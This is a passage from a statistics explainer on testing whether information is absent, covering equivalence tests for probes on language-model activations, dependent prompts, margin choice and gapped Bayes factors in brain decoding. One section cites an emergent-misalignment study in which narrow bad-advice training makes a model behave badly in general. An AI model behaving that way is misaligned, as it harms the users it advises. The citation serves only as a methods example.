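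Theory suggests that testing a classifier's accuracy loses a moderate amount of power. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) analyses a linear classifier trained on half the data and tested on the rest, with two bell-shaped classes of known spread. It shows that, apart from constant factors, the accuracy test's power depends on the sample size, the number of dimensions and the distance between the classes in the same way as the best possible test's power. When the classes are very close together, the paper's formulas imply that the accuracy test needs √(2π), or about 2.5, times as many examples as the best test. Rosenblatt and colleagues derive a factor of at least 6.3 from the same results. They seem to have squared the 2.5, which would be correct if the signal grew with the square root of the sample size, but here it grows in direct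 proportion. A later version of the work, *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021), also shows that Hotelling's test is optimal when the number of dimensions grows more slowly than the sample.

Language-model activations often have thousands of dimensions, which makes the noise in each direction hard to estimate. Regularised versions of Hotelling's test simplify the estimate, but in the simulations they tended to miss differences in directions where the data varied little. A test of averages also cannot detect a property that changes the shape of the distribution but not its average, as with the two on/off units. A claim about what a particular decoder can extract has to be tested with that decoder's score.

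### Two one-sided tests

A more sensitive statistic still doesn't turn a non-significant result into evidence of absence. For that, the researcher has to reverse the burden of proof by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the margin and then trying to reject that assumption. The standard equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of three percentage points, the steps in the running example are:

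1. Assume that the true accuracy is 53% or more. Even at exactly 53%, the probe would average 1,060 correct answers and would get 1,020 or fewer only about 4% of the time. At the 5% level, the researcher rejects the assumption.
2. Assume that the true accuracy is 47% or less. At exactly 47%, the probe would get 1,020 or more correct about 0.02% of the time, so the researcher rejects this too.
3. Report the larger of the two p-values, 0.04. The true accuracy lies between 47% and 53%.

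The lower limit matters because reversing the answers of a probe that is right 45% of the time gives one that is right 55% of the time, so both contain equal amounts of information.

Masharipov and colleagues explain that running both tests at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side. In the running example, the interval runs from 49.2% to 52.8%, so the equivalence test passes with a margin of three points but fails with a margin of two, where the p-value is 0.19. The data are inconclusive at the two-point margin because the researcher can reject neither guessing nor an accuracy of 52%.

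A significance test and an equivalence test can also both succeed. If a probe got 51% of 200,000 prompts right, the 90% interval would run from 50.8% to 51.2%. The probe's accuracy would be clearly above chance and within two points of it.

Equivalence tests can also have low power, and it is easy to design one that a purely guessing probe has little chance of passing. The table gives such a probe's chance of passing with 2,000 independent prompts, and the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance.

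| Margin, percentage points | Chance that a guessing probe passes with 2,000 prompts | Prompts needed if the probe is guessing | Prompts needed if its true accuracy is 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 21,400 | no number is enough |
| 2 | 12% | 5,400 | 15,500 |
| 3 | 71% | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| 5 | over 99% | 860 | 1,000 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the required sample size. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives similar tables for showing that a compressed model is as accurate as the original. The sample sizes in those tables are somewhat too small for the stated power of 80%. Singh's formula accounts for the risk of failing one of the two tests but omits the risk of failing the other, so a compressed model with no true difference in accuracy has about a 60% chance of passing both.

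### The tightest margin the data support

A researcher can report the smallest margin that would pass the equivalence test, instead of whether one chosen margin passes. This is the observed distance from chance plus 1.645 standard errors. In the running example the distance is 1.00 point and the standard error is 1.118 points, so the smallest margin is 1.00 + 1.84 = 2.84 points. Readers can compare this with the effect size they care about, and see that the data exclude an effect of five points but not one of two.

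*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a null result using an equivalence test, though on models' own reports rather than on a probe. Ferrara altered activations inside open-weight language models and asked the models whether their computation had changed. The score was the AUROC for telling real alterations from sham runs in which nothing had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of trials from two models, it was about 50.07%, where chance is 50%. At the 5% level, the test supported a margin of 0.11 percentage points around chance, but not 0.10 points (p = 0.081). A related measure of discrimination, d′, is zero at chance. Its estimate was 0.0039, and the 95% interval excluded zero. An ordinary significance test would therefore have detected an effect, although an AUROC of 50.1% means ranking only about one more pair in a thousand correctly than guessing would.

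The bound accounts only for sampling error. Ferrara left out pairs with an unreadable answer. Counting unreadable answers as reports of no change moved d′ from 0.0039 to −0.1217. If AUROC moved in proportion, it would have dropped about two points below chance, roughly 20 times the supposed bound. The narrow bound therefore depends on how the analyst treats missing answers, and more trials would not remove this dependence.

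Ferrara's results also show that a tight bound on the information one method can read does not limit what other methods can read. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer on every scorable trial, so its AUROC was exactly 50%. But the confidence it attached to that answer distinguished real from sham alterations with an AUROC of 64.7%, and a linear probe on its activations detected the alterations with 95.8% accuracy.

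### Prompts that are not independent

All the calculations for the running example assume that the prompts are independent. Researchers often build test sets by filling in templates, and a probe may do well on some templates and badly on others. Suppose the 2,000 prompts come from 100 templates with 20 prompts each, and the probe's correctness on two prompts from the same template has a correlation of 0.05. When accuracy is near 50%, this weak dependence means that the probe gets both prompts right or both wrong about 52.5% of the time instead of 50%.

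The variance of the overall accuracy rises by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95.

The 2,000 prompts therefore provide only about as much information as 1,026 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.12 to 1.56 points, and the 90% interval now runs from 48.4% to 53.6%. Because the upper limit is more than three points above chance, the test no longer supports the claim that the probe is within three points of chance, even though the probe's answers are the same. A probe that guessed at random would have had only about a 22% chance of passing.

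Adding more prompts from the same templates helps little. If prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.05, 100 templates can never provide as much precision as more than 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 independent prompts. Getting past that limit requires new templates.

The correlation between results on prompts from the same template is likely to be high if those prompts all have the same label, because the probe then tends to get them all right or all wrong. If each template has equal numbers of yes and no prompts, a probe that only recognises the template gets half of them right, which is no better than chance. To allow for dependence, a researcher can calculate the accuracy on each template and treat the 100 accuracies as the data, or resample whole templates to estimate the standard error.

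*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how a claim of absence can depend on the choice of unit. In emergent misalignment, training a language model on narrow bad advice makes it behave badly in general. One experiment tested whether an edit to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct could weaken the model's tendency to be a bad assistant more than its ability to depict a bad character. Nadaf measured the effect on the tendency with 195 test rows and the effect on the ability with 120, and found no significant difference between the two effects (p = 0.43).

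Nadaf had fixed an equivalence band of ±0.4 standard deviations before the run. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.334 to 0.139, fell inside the band, which is a stricter test than using the usual 90% interval. But the 195 rows were 75 prompts with two or three alternative answers each, and the 120 rows were 24 items in five framings. When Nadaf recalculated the interval with prompts as the unit, its lower end fell outside the band, and the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect rose above 0.4 standard deviations. The estimate had the same sign and still wasn't significant, but Nadaf concludes that the experiment shows "an absence, not a bounded absence", meaning that it found no effect but did not establish how large a missed effect might be.

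The gap between rows and independent units was much larger in another test set from the same work, which had 5,200 generated answers to only eight questions.

A probe's score also varies with its training set. Resampling prompts or templates leaves the trained probe fixed, so the resulting interval doesn't include this variation. For comparisons between separately trained models, Nadaf adds the variance between training runs to the variance between prompts. Similarly, to make a claim about linear probes trained in a certain way, and not just about one of them, a researcher should train several on different samples and include the variation between them.

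### Claims about every layer

Researchers usually probe more than one layer of a network. Suppose they probe all 12 layers and want to claim that no layer allows an accuracy of 53% or more. The equivalence test then has to pass at every layer, but each test can use the ordinary 5% level, with no correction for the number of tests. If the claim is false, at least one layer has a true accuracy of 53% or more, and that layer's test passes by mistake at most 5% of the time. The overall claim requires that test to pass, so it too is wrongly accepted at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

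A claim that the property is present in at least one of the 12 layers does need the correction described earlier, because testing more layers raises the chance of a false positive. A claim that it is absent from all 12 must pass the test at every layer, so testing more layers makes the claim harder to establish.

Requiring all 12 layers to pass the equivalence test reduces its power. If all 12 probes are at chance accuracy and their errors are independent, each passes a three-point margin with a probability of 71% on 2,000 prompts, but all 12 pass less than 2% of the time. Raising the probability that all 12 pass to 80% takes about 4,450 prompts, compared with 2,400 for one layer. Neighbouring layers usually have similar activations, so the probes' errors are probably correlated and the actual loss of power is smaller.

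The tightest margin that holds for the whole network is the largest of the individual layers' margins. With 12 independent probes at chance accuracy and 2,000 prompts, the highest-scoring probe averages about 51.8%, with an upper confidence limit of about 53.7%. Reporting only the lowest-scoring layer gives a tighter margin, but that margin applies only to that layer.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used the same rule to check a baseline. They wanted to know whether a model's activations help predict its errors beyond what can be learned from its prompts and outputs. They combined five kinds of prompt and output information into one baseline, and first checked that combining them had not made its predictions worse. The baseline had to pass five one-sided tests, each showing that its AUROC was no more than 0.02 below that of one of the individual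 predictors. They resampled all the answers to a prompt together to allow for dependence between them.

### Justifying the margin

The data determine which margins pass the test, but how small a margin must be to ignore depends on what the claim is for. If the worry is that someone could guess a private attribute from stolen activations, an accuracy of 53% means three more correct guesses per hundred people than flipping a coin would give. Whether this is tolerable depends on the harm and on who those three people are. As the earlier calculation in bits showed, an accuracy of 53% can mean that the representation reveals the attribute completely for 6% of people. If that possibility matters, the margin should be set on a quantity other than average accuracy.

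If practical consequences don't suggest a margin, a researcher can set one relative to a known effect. A probe that reaches 90% on a property known to be present is 40 points above chance, so a three-point margin is 7.5% of that effect. In an experiment on mixing training data from several domains, Nadaf sets the bound at 40% of the average effect of half the data budget from a single domain. The band of ±0.4 standard deviations is harder to interpret, because a noisier measurement has a larger standard deviation, which widens the band in the original units.

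Some researchers will choose a three-point margin only because they can run 2,400 prompts but not 21,400. That is a fair reason to make a weaker claim if they state it openly, but it doesn't make a three-point difference negligible.

Whatever the reason for choosing a margin, it has to be chosen before the results are known. Someone who already knows that the interval ends at 52.84% can choose a margin of 2.9 points and be certain of passing, so the test's 5% error rate no longer applies. Li and colleagues fixed their tolerance of 0.02 before the formal analysis had access to the true labels. Setting a margin in advance seems to be uncommon, at least in the neighbouring field of model compression. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model performed as well as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

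Reporting the tightest supported margin removes the temptation to choose a convenient one, but readers still have to decide whether it is small, and other choices in the analysis can change the result just as much. On one arithmetic benchmark, Singh changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its text, and the measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. Before researchers use a probe to test whether information is absent, their plan should therefore also fix the layers, the token position, the unit of analysis and the treatment of missing or ambiguous labels.

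## Bayes factors with null intervals in brain decoding

Unlike an equivalence test, which can establish that a probe's accuracy lies inside a margin, a Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favour no effect over some effect. A growing number of neuroscientists use Bayes factors to argue that brain recordings contain no information about something a participant saw or did. They often use a version that leaves small effects out of both hypotheses. With this version, a small real effect can produce strong evidence for no effect.

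### How a Bayes factor compares two hypotheses

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. For a null hypothesis H₀ and an alternative H₁,

BF₀₁ = p(data | H₀) / p(data | H₁).

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable under the null as under the alternative, and a Bayes factor of 1 means that they are equally probable under both. Many papers report the inverse, in which small values support the null.

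The Bayes factor depends on the alternative as much as on the null. In the running example, 1,020 correct answers out of 2,000 are as probable if the probe's true accuracy is 52% as if it is guessing, because 51% lies midway between the two. (The earlier ratio of about two to one used only the fact that the result wasn't significant. With the exact count, the ratio is one to one.) Against a true accuracy of 53%, the same count favours guessing by 3.3 to 1. Against 60%, it favours guessing by more than 100 trillion to 1. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder discuss evidence as bearing on competing claims in *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence*, and a researcher who reports evidence for absence has to say which alternative it was compared with.

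Most alternatives don't name a single effect size. The researcher then chooses a *prior*, a distribution that gives each possible effect size d a weight g(d), and averages over it:

p(data | H₁) = ∫ p(data | d) · g(d) dd.

*Using Bayes factor hypothesis testing in neuroscience to establish evidence of absence* recommends this approach because, unlike a non-significant p-value, it distinguishes absence of evidence (a Bayes factor close to 1) from evidence of absence (a Bayes factor that clearly favours the null).

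### The default t-test and the interval null

In brain decoding, researchers usually train a separate classifier on each participant's recordings, which gives one accuracy per participant. The standardised effect size δ is the mean accuracy minus chance, divided by the standard deviation of accuracy across participants. If the mean accuracy is 52%, chance is 50% and the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, δ is 0.5.

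The default Bayesian t-test compares δ = 0 with an alternative whose prior is a Cauchy distribution. This is a bell-like curve with heavy tails, so it allows for occasional very large effects. Its usual width is 0.707, which means that half of the probability lies between −0.707 and 0.707. Researchers who expect only above-chance accuracy use the positive half of the curve:

g(d) = (2 / (π · 0.707)) · 1 / (1 + d²/0.5), for d above 0.

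This half-Cauchy prior puts 39% of its probability on effects below 0.5.

A null hypothesis of exactly zero may be stricter than necessary, so Morey and Rouder (2011), in *Bayes factor approaches for testing interval null hypotheses*, proposed Bayes factors for nulls that cover a range. A researcher might compare effects between 0 and 0.5 with effects above 0.5, dividing the prior between the two ranges. Every positive effect then belongs to one hypothesis or the other. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)* (2019) describes the equivalence test as the frequentist approach to the same problem and notes that a Bayes factor treats the two hypotheses more equally.

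### The colour experiment and the recommended gap

The version common in brain decoding comes from Teichmann, Moerel and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirically Driven Guide on Using Bayes Factors for M/EEG Decoding*. They reanalysed an experiment in which 18 people looked at red and green shapes for 1,600 trials while magnetoencephalography (MEG) sensors around the head recorded the magnetic fields of brain activity. Each shape appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the analysis ran from 100 milliseconds before it appeared to 800 milliseconds after. At every 5-millisecond step, they trained a linear classifier to tell red from green on 80% of the trials and tested it on the rest.

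Before the shape appears, the brain can't yet contain information about its colour, so a good method should find evidence for the null in that period. Teichmann and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor at each time step with alternatives that started at effect sizes of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Alternatives starting at 0.5 or 0.8 gave much stronger evidence for the null than those starting at 0 or 0.2. At times when colour was easy to decode, the starting point made little difference. Changing the width of the prior from 0.707 to 1 or 1.414 also had little effect.

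To choose among the starting points, they surveyed several of their own earlier studies and recorded the largest effect size in each analysis before and after the stimulus. The average maximum was 0.39 before the stimulus and 1.91 after it. Some analyses reached about 0.5 before the stimulus, when there was nothing to decode. They recommended an alternative that runs from 0.5 to infinity.

They also simulated 1,000 data sets for each combination of sample size and true effect, with effects from 0 to 1. When the alternative hypothesis started at an effect of 0.5 and the true effect was very small, small samples were enough to produce substantial evidence for the null. When the alternative started at zero, they found it almost impossible to obtain such evidence, even if the true effect was zero. For true effects between 0 and 0.5, small samples tended to be inconclusive. Larger samples often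 gave evidence for one hypothesis or the other, but for some intermediate effects the Bayes factor stayed inconclusive however many participants they added.

Finally, they cut the colour data down to imitate a pilot study. With 160 trials per person, even the data from all 18 participants didn't provide enough evidence at the moment when colour was easiest to decode. They also tried a rule for ending data collection once 80% of the time steps had a Bayes factor above 6 in either direction. Data from nine participants with 1,600 trials each met this rule, as did data from 18 participants with 400 trials each.

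### Effects that belong to neither hypothesis

Teichmann and colleagues compare a null of δ = 0 with an alternative that starts at 0.5, so an effect of 0.2 or 0.4 belongs to neither hypothesis. They describe the starting point as a way to "allow for small effects under the null hypothesis", but it only removes those effects from the alternative.

The software may have contributed to the confusion. In the statistics package they used, the setting for this range is called "null interval", but the package compares the chosen interval with the point zero. With a range of 0.5 to infinity, it returns one Bayes factor for effects above 0.5 against zero, and another for all remaining effects against zero. Dividing the second by the first gives an interval test of effects below 0.5 against effects above 0.5.

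Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing*, describe the comparison accurately. They call the prior "notched" and say that it sets a point null against effects above 0.5, to test for decoding substantially, rather than marginally, above chance. This is a sensible way to look for large effects. When the Bayes factor favours the null, it shows only that zero explains the data better than a large effect does, but a reader may take it as evidence that the effect is zero.

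### How fast the evidence grows

A simplified case shows what happens to an effect inside the gap. Suppose that each of n participants provides one score, the excess over chance divided by a known standard deviation, and that the scores follow a bell curve around the true effect δ. Let m be their mean. Under a hypothesised effect d, the probability of the data is proportional to exp(−n(m − d)²/2). Comparing d = 0 with d = 0.5 gives

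ln BF₀₁ = n(m − 0.5)²/2 − n·m²/2 = n(0.25 − m)/2.

Since m equals δ on average, the evidence for the null grows by about (0.25 − δ)/2 nats per participant, where each nat multiplies the Bayes factor by about 2.7. The alternative also includes effects larger than 0.5, but when m is below 0.5, those closest to 0.5 fit best and dominate the average. The others add only a term that grows with the logarithm of n.

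The growth changes sign at 0.25, midway between the null and the edge of the alternative. If the true effect is 0.2, each participant adds about 0.025 nats of evidence for zero, and a large enough study will wrongly favour "no information" arbitrarily strongly. If the true effect is 0.3, a large enough study will instead wrongly favour an effect above 0.5. At 0.25, the evidence hardly grows in either direction, which probably explains why extra participants didn't help for some simulated effects.

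If the alternative starts at zero and the true effect is zero, the Bayes factor for the null grows only as about 0.89 · √n, because the alternative includes tiny effects that predict the data almost as well as zero does. As the number of participants n grows, the range of effects that still fit the data, and the share of the prior within it, shrink in proportion to 1/√n. But if the true effect is 0.2, the Bayes factor eventually favours the alternative, as it should.

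The table gives Bayes factors for the null in this simplified case, when the sample mean happens to equal the true effect. A value of 1/17, for example, means the data favour the alternative by 17 to 1.

| True effect | Participants | Zero against effects above 0 | Zero against effects above 0.5 | Effects from 0 to 0.5 against effects above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.3 | 160 | 92 |
| 0 | 100 | 9.0 | 14 million | 4 million |
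| 0 | 400 | 18 | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 0.2 | 20 | 1.9 | 15 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 1/1.5 | 420 | 1,600 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 1/310 | 2.8 million | 2 billion |
| 0.3 | 20 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 1/17 | 2.1 | 89 |
| 0.3 | 400 | 1/6 million | 1/250 | 63,000 |

When the true effect is 0.2, the interval test in the last column also produces large Bayes factors, but they support the true claim that the effect is below 0.5, whereas the version with the gap wrongly supports the claim that the effect is zero. With 100 participants and a sample mean of 0.2, the version with the gap favours zero by 420 to 1, even though an ordinary significance test on the same data shows above-chance decoding (p = 0.02).

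Sample means vary, so not every study would show this conflict. With 100 participants and a true effect of 0.2, about 64% of studies would find decoding significantly above chance, and about 76% would favour the null by at least 10 to 1 when the alternative starts at an effect of 0.5.

### The reasons for the gap

Teichmann and colleagues have a practical reason for the gap. With 18 participants whose mean is exactly at chance, the default test favours the null by only 4 to 1 when the alternative starts at zero. Reaching 6 to 1 takes about 42 participants, which is a lot for a brain-imaging experiment. Starting the alternative at 0.5 raises the Bayes factor for the same data from 4 to about 110, because the test then has to rule out only large effects, which takes fewer participants than ruling out small ones. "Almost impossible" is also a little strong for the test without a gap, which favours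 the null by 9 to 1 when 100 participants average exactly at chance.

They also argue that the observed chance level can differ from the theoretical one, citing the survey of pre-stimulus effects. But the survey recorded the largest estimate in each analysis, and the largest of many noisy estimates is well above zero even if every true effect is zero. With 18 participants, the standard error of an estimated effect size is about 0.24. A recording like the one in the colour experiment has 20 time steps before the stimulus. If the estimates at those steps were independent and pure noise, the largest would average about 0.44. Estimates at neighbouring time steps are correlated, so the real figure should be somewhat lower, close to the 0.39 that the survey found. A Bayes factor already allows for this sampling noise. The noise also shrinks as studies get larger, whereas a gap of 0.5 stays the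 same.

If a flaw in the procedure pushed pre-stimulus accuracy above 50%, the pre-stimulus effects would be real, and a point null at zero would be the wrong hypothesis. The researcher would have to widen the null to include the effects that the flaw can produce, or measure the actual chance level and compare the results with that.

A further reason is that effects below 0.5 may be too small to matter. However, the size of a standardised effect depends on measurement noise, as does Nadaf's equivalence band. Suppose that everyone's true accuracy is 51%. If each person contributes 100 independent test trials, chance variation alone gives the accuracies a standard deviation of about 5 points, and δ is 0.2. With 1,600 trials each, the standard deviation drops to 1.25 points and δ rises to 0.8. The same amount of information would count as evidence of absence in the short experiment and as evidence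 of presence in the long one, which wouldn't happen with a margin in percentage points or bits.

### What a group mean at chance implies about individuals

Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, point out that a person's true decoding accuracy is never below chance when a classifier trains and tests on the same pair of conditions. It is above chance if the person's data contain a usable difference between the conditions, and at chance otherwise. Measured accuracies fall below 50% only because of noise. A group's average true accuracy is therefore at chance only if every person's is. The same does not hold for the average difference in a brain region's activity between two conditions, which can be zero even though the region responds in everyone, because activity may rise in some people and fall in others. A classifier can use a fall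 as easily as a rise, so both produce above-chance accuracy.

If no individual's true accuracy can be below chance, the group average can equal chance only if everyone's does. The null hypothesis δ = 0 is then a claim about every person in the population, so rejecting it shows only that some people's data contain the information. In simulations by Allefeld and colleagues, a t-test on accuracies was often significant at the group level when only a small minority of people had any effect. Larger differences between people's responses made a significant result more likely, although such differences normally make it harder to establish what is typical of a population.

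A small average effect may reflect a large effect in a few people, which matters for a claim of absence. Suppose one person in ten has a true accuracy of 60%, everyone else is at chance, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The group mean is 51% and the standard deviation across people is about 5.8 points, so δ is about 0.17. Because this is below 0.25, a Bayes factor with an alternative starting at 0.5 would increasingly favour the null, here that nobody's data contain the information, as the study grew. The same would happen for any share of affected people up to about 15%.

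Allefeld and colleagues suggest estimating prevalence, the share of people who have an effect, instead of the group mean. Their method uses the lowest accuracy in the sample. Let p be the probability that a person without any effect would score at least that high. If a share γ of the population has an effect, then the probability that all N participants score at least that high is no more than

[(1 − γ) · p + γ]^N.

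If this is small for a given γ, the true share is probably larger than γ. The method thus sets a lower limit on prevalence, which helps to show that information is common. Showing that it is absent requires an upper limit, which depends on how reliably the experiment would detect the effect in a person who has it. Even if detection were certain and none of 29 participants showed an effect, the 95% upper limit on prevalence would be about 10%.

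Allefeld and colleagues mention an exception to the argument, called cross-decoding, in which a classifier is trained on one pair of conditions and tested on another. In *Decoding Remapped Spatial Information in the Peri-Saccadic Period*, Moran, Johnson and colleagues (2024) recorded EEG (electrical activity at the scalp) from 18 people and trained classifiers to tell whether a pattern had appeared to the left or right of the point where the person was looking. They then tested the classifiers on patterns to the left or right of a second point, further across the screen. Accuracy fell to 47% and 45% in two groups of trials in which an eye movement followed the pattern after a relatively long delay. This is probably because a pattern to the left of the second point was closest to the right-hand training position, so the classifier tended to label it "right". Accuracy systematically below chance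 is evidence of information, as it was for the earlier probe that was right 45% of the time.

### How recent studies choose the alternative

Moran and colleagues used no gap. Their alternative included effects of any size in both directions, so their test could detect the reversal. However, they excluded nine of 28 volunteers after a screening session because the classifiers couldn't decode position well enough from those volunteers' recordings. Their group results therefore describe people whose EEG allows this kind of decoding.

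Moerel and colleagues recorded EEG from 16 people who viewed 60 objects in eight rotations, and used an alternative hypothesis that covered effects from 0.5 upward. When they compared two analyses, either of which could be better, they excluded effects between −0.5 and 0.5 from the alternative. Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers (2025), in *Mapping object space dimensions*, excluded the same range when testing decoding accuracy itself, to capture evidence of below-chance decoding. By Allefeld and colleagues' argument, this makes sense for cross-decoding, which was one of Kidder and colleagues' analyses, but is of little use when a classifier trains and tests on the same conditions.

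In *Rapid visual engagement in neural processing of detailed touch interactions*, Smit, Ramírez-Haro and colleagues (2025) used different alternative hypotheses in different analyses. Eighty people watched short videos of hands being touched while EEG recorded their brain activity. For decoding over time with all 64 electrodes, the researchers excluded effects between 0 and 0.5 from the alternative as too small to be relevant. They included these effects when they decoded from small groups of electrodes or single frequency bands, because they expected smaller effects there. This is reasonable if the aim is to find effects, but it means that an effect of 0.3 can belong to the alternative in one analysis and to neither hypothesis in another.

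All four studies used the default width of 0.707. The table shows how strongly each set-up would favour the null if the average accuracy were exactly at chance.

| Study | Participants | Effects included in the alternative | Factor for the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran and colleagues | 18 | any size, both directions | 4 |
| Moerel and colleagues | 16 | above 0.5 | 80 |
| Kidder and colleagues | 20 | below −0.5 or above 0.5 | 160 |
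| Smit and colleagues, frequency bands | 80 | above 0 | 8 |
| Smit and colleagues, decoding over time | 80 | above 0.5 | 960,000 |

Readers need to know the alternative hypothesis to compare these Bayes factors across studies or between the two analyses by Smit and colleagues. Teichmann and colleagues say that an advantage of Bayes factors is that they are directly comparable between analyses, but this holds only when the analyses use the same prior and the same gap.

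### A claim of distinct representations

Most of these studies draw their main conclusions about when information is present, and evidence for the null is less important. Barnett and Fleming (2026), in *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain*, base their main conclusion on evidence for the null. They tested whether the brain represents the number zero in the same way as the failure to see something. They recorded MEG from 29 people in three tasks. In one, participants reported whether they had seen a faint striped pattern in visual noise. In the other two, participants compared the averages of two sets of numbers, shown either as numerals or as groups of dots, with zero as an empty square.

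Barnett and Fleming trained a classifier to distinguish "absent" from "present" reports in the first task, and tested whether it could distinguish zero from other numbers in the other tasks. They also did the reverse. If the brain used a shared code for absence, the classifiers should transfer between tasks. Their alternative hypothesis was one-sided and started at 0.5, which they justified with the survey by Teichmann and colleagues.

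Averaged from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the stimulus, the base-10 log Bayes factors ranged from −2.16 to −3.44. These values favour the null by between about 140 to 1 and 2,800 to 1, and Barnett and Fleming describe the evidence for distinct representations as decisive. However, with 29 participants and this alternative, a mean accuracy exactly at chance gives a factor of about 660 for the null, or a logarithm of −2.8. If the alternative started at zero, the same result would give a factor of about 5, which is moderate evidence on the scale they use. Much of the evidence's apparent strength therefore comes from leaving small shared effects out of the comparison.

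The data count against a large shared effect. If 29 participants average exactly at chance, a one-sided 95% confidence limit excludes effects above about 0.3, but not an effect of 0.2. A shared code could easily produce an effect of that size if it contributed only a small part of the signal in each task, or if only a minority of people used it.

Barnett and Fleming included good controls for the possibility that classifiers generally fail to transfer between tasks. All three tasks used both blue and orange stimuli, and classifiers trained on colour in one task succeeded in the others. Classifiers for zero also transferred between numerals and dots, with average Bayes factors of about 12 and 5 in favour of transfer. These controls show that the method can detect codes shared between tasks, but not that it would detect a weaker shared code.

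The one-sided alternative also causes a problem for these cross-decoding analyses. If a classifier trained on one task were systematically wrong in another, as in the experiment by Moran and colleagues, the two tasks would share information. But the Bayes factor would count this negative effect as evidence that the representations are distinct, because it fits an effect of zero better than one above 0.5.

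The one exception to the lack of transfer came about 300 milliseconds after the stimulus, when the factor for transfer between empty squares and unseen patterns briefly reached about 68 to 1, though the average over the whole period still favoured the null. Barnett and Fleming suspected that the two kinds of stimulus looked alike, since both lack the contrast of a visible pattern. To check, they trained a classifier that could also use the physical presence of the striped pattern, and it transferred to the empty squares between 100 and 300 milliseconds, with a peak factor of nearly 1,800 to 1. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out a weak shared code for absence at the same moment.

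## Bayes factors applied to model activations

In brain decoding, a Bayes factor compares participants' average accuracy with how much accuracy varies between them. A researcher who probes a language model usually has only one network, and must choose what to use in place of participants. That choice determines which population the result describes, and can change the standardised effect size more than a hundredfold for the same accuracy.

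### What can take the participants' place

Each participant has a different brain, a separately trained classifier and a separate set of trials, so the variation between participants reflects all three. With a neural network, a researcher can vary the network, the probe or the data while keeping the other two fixed.

The simplest unit of analysis is the prompt. Each prompt contributes one right or wrong answer from the probe, and the result describes how that trained probe would do on more prompts of the same kind. This suits a claim about a single released model, such as that its activations don't reveal a user's nationality. Prompts from a shared template provide less evidence than independent ones, as they do in an equivalence test.

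Many researchers instead train the probe several times with different random seeds, which set its starting weights and the order of its training examples. The result then applies only to further runs of the same procedure on the same data. Suppose 20 seeds average 50.5% on the same 2,000 test prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A t-test across the seeds gives a p-value below one in a million. But all 20 probes are scored on the same sample of prompts, and a probe that guessed at random would score 50.5% or more about a third of the time. The scores of independent guessers would have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the smaller spread here mainly shows that the probes get the same prompts right. A linear probe with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) has a single best solution, so if training ran to completion, every seed would give the same score, the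 standard deviation would be zero, and the effect size would be infinite.

Cross-validation divides the data into folds and tests a probe on each fold after training it on the others. Fold scores reflect variation in both training and test prompts, but they aren't independent because the training sets overlap. With ten folds, any two training sets share eight ninths of their prompts. The standardised effect size also depends on the number of folds. If a probe gets 51% of 2,000 prompts right, chance variation gives the fold scores a standard deviation of about 2.5 points with five folds and 5 points with 20, so the standardised effect size is about 0.4 with five folds and 0.2 with 20.

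The closest equivalent of a participant is a separately trained network with its own probe and test prompts. If the networks share an architecture and training data but start from different random weights, the result applies to networks trained in that way. Training enough of them takes a lot of compute. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compared how well activations match brain recordings in networks trained on short stories, networks trained on code, and networks with random weights, treating each separately initialised network as one unit. On one benchmark, the networks trained on stories scored 0.053 higher than those trained on code, with a 95% interval from 0.046 to 0.060. The networks trained on code scored only 0.004 higher than the random ones, but the interval was wider, from −0.032 to 0.040, because the comparison had only about as many degrees of freedom as three random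 networks would provide. It therefore can't rule out an effect of code training three quarters as large as the gap between stories and code.

Testing released models from different developers may not justify a broader claim, because these models are not a random sample from a defined population, and many of them share training data or descend from one another.

### Why a threshold of 0.5 does not transfer

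Teichmann and colleagues recommended an alternative hypothesis that starts at a standardised effect size of 0.5. For a network, the accuracy that corresponds to that effect size depends on the unit.

| Unit | Standard deviation, percentage points | Accuracy at an effect size of 0.5 | Population the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds of one probe | 0.3 | 50.15% | further training runs on the same data |
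| Ten folds of 200 prompts | 3.5 | 51.8% | probes trained on similar samples |
| Separately trained networks | 15 | 57.5% | networks from the same recipe |
| Single prompts | 45 | 72.4% | further prompts, for this probe |

The values for seeds and networks are examples, while those for folds and prompts follow from the binomial distribution. If prompts are the unit of analysis, an alternative hypothesis that starts at a standardized effect size of 0.5 would exclude every accuracy between 50% and 72%.

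The 20 seeds above have an effect size of 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. If a researcher instead probes 20 separately trained networks, and the probes score 90% on three and 50% on the other 17, the mean is 56% and the standard deviation is about 15 points, so the effect size is 0.4. In the simplified calculation from brain decoding, with an alternative hypothesis of effect sizes from 0.5 upward, the Bayes factor for the seeds overwhelmingly favours the presence of information. For the networks it slightly favours absence, by about 1.3 to 1, although three of them clearly contain the information.

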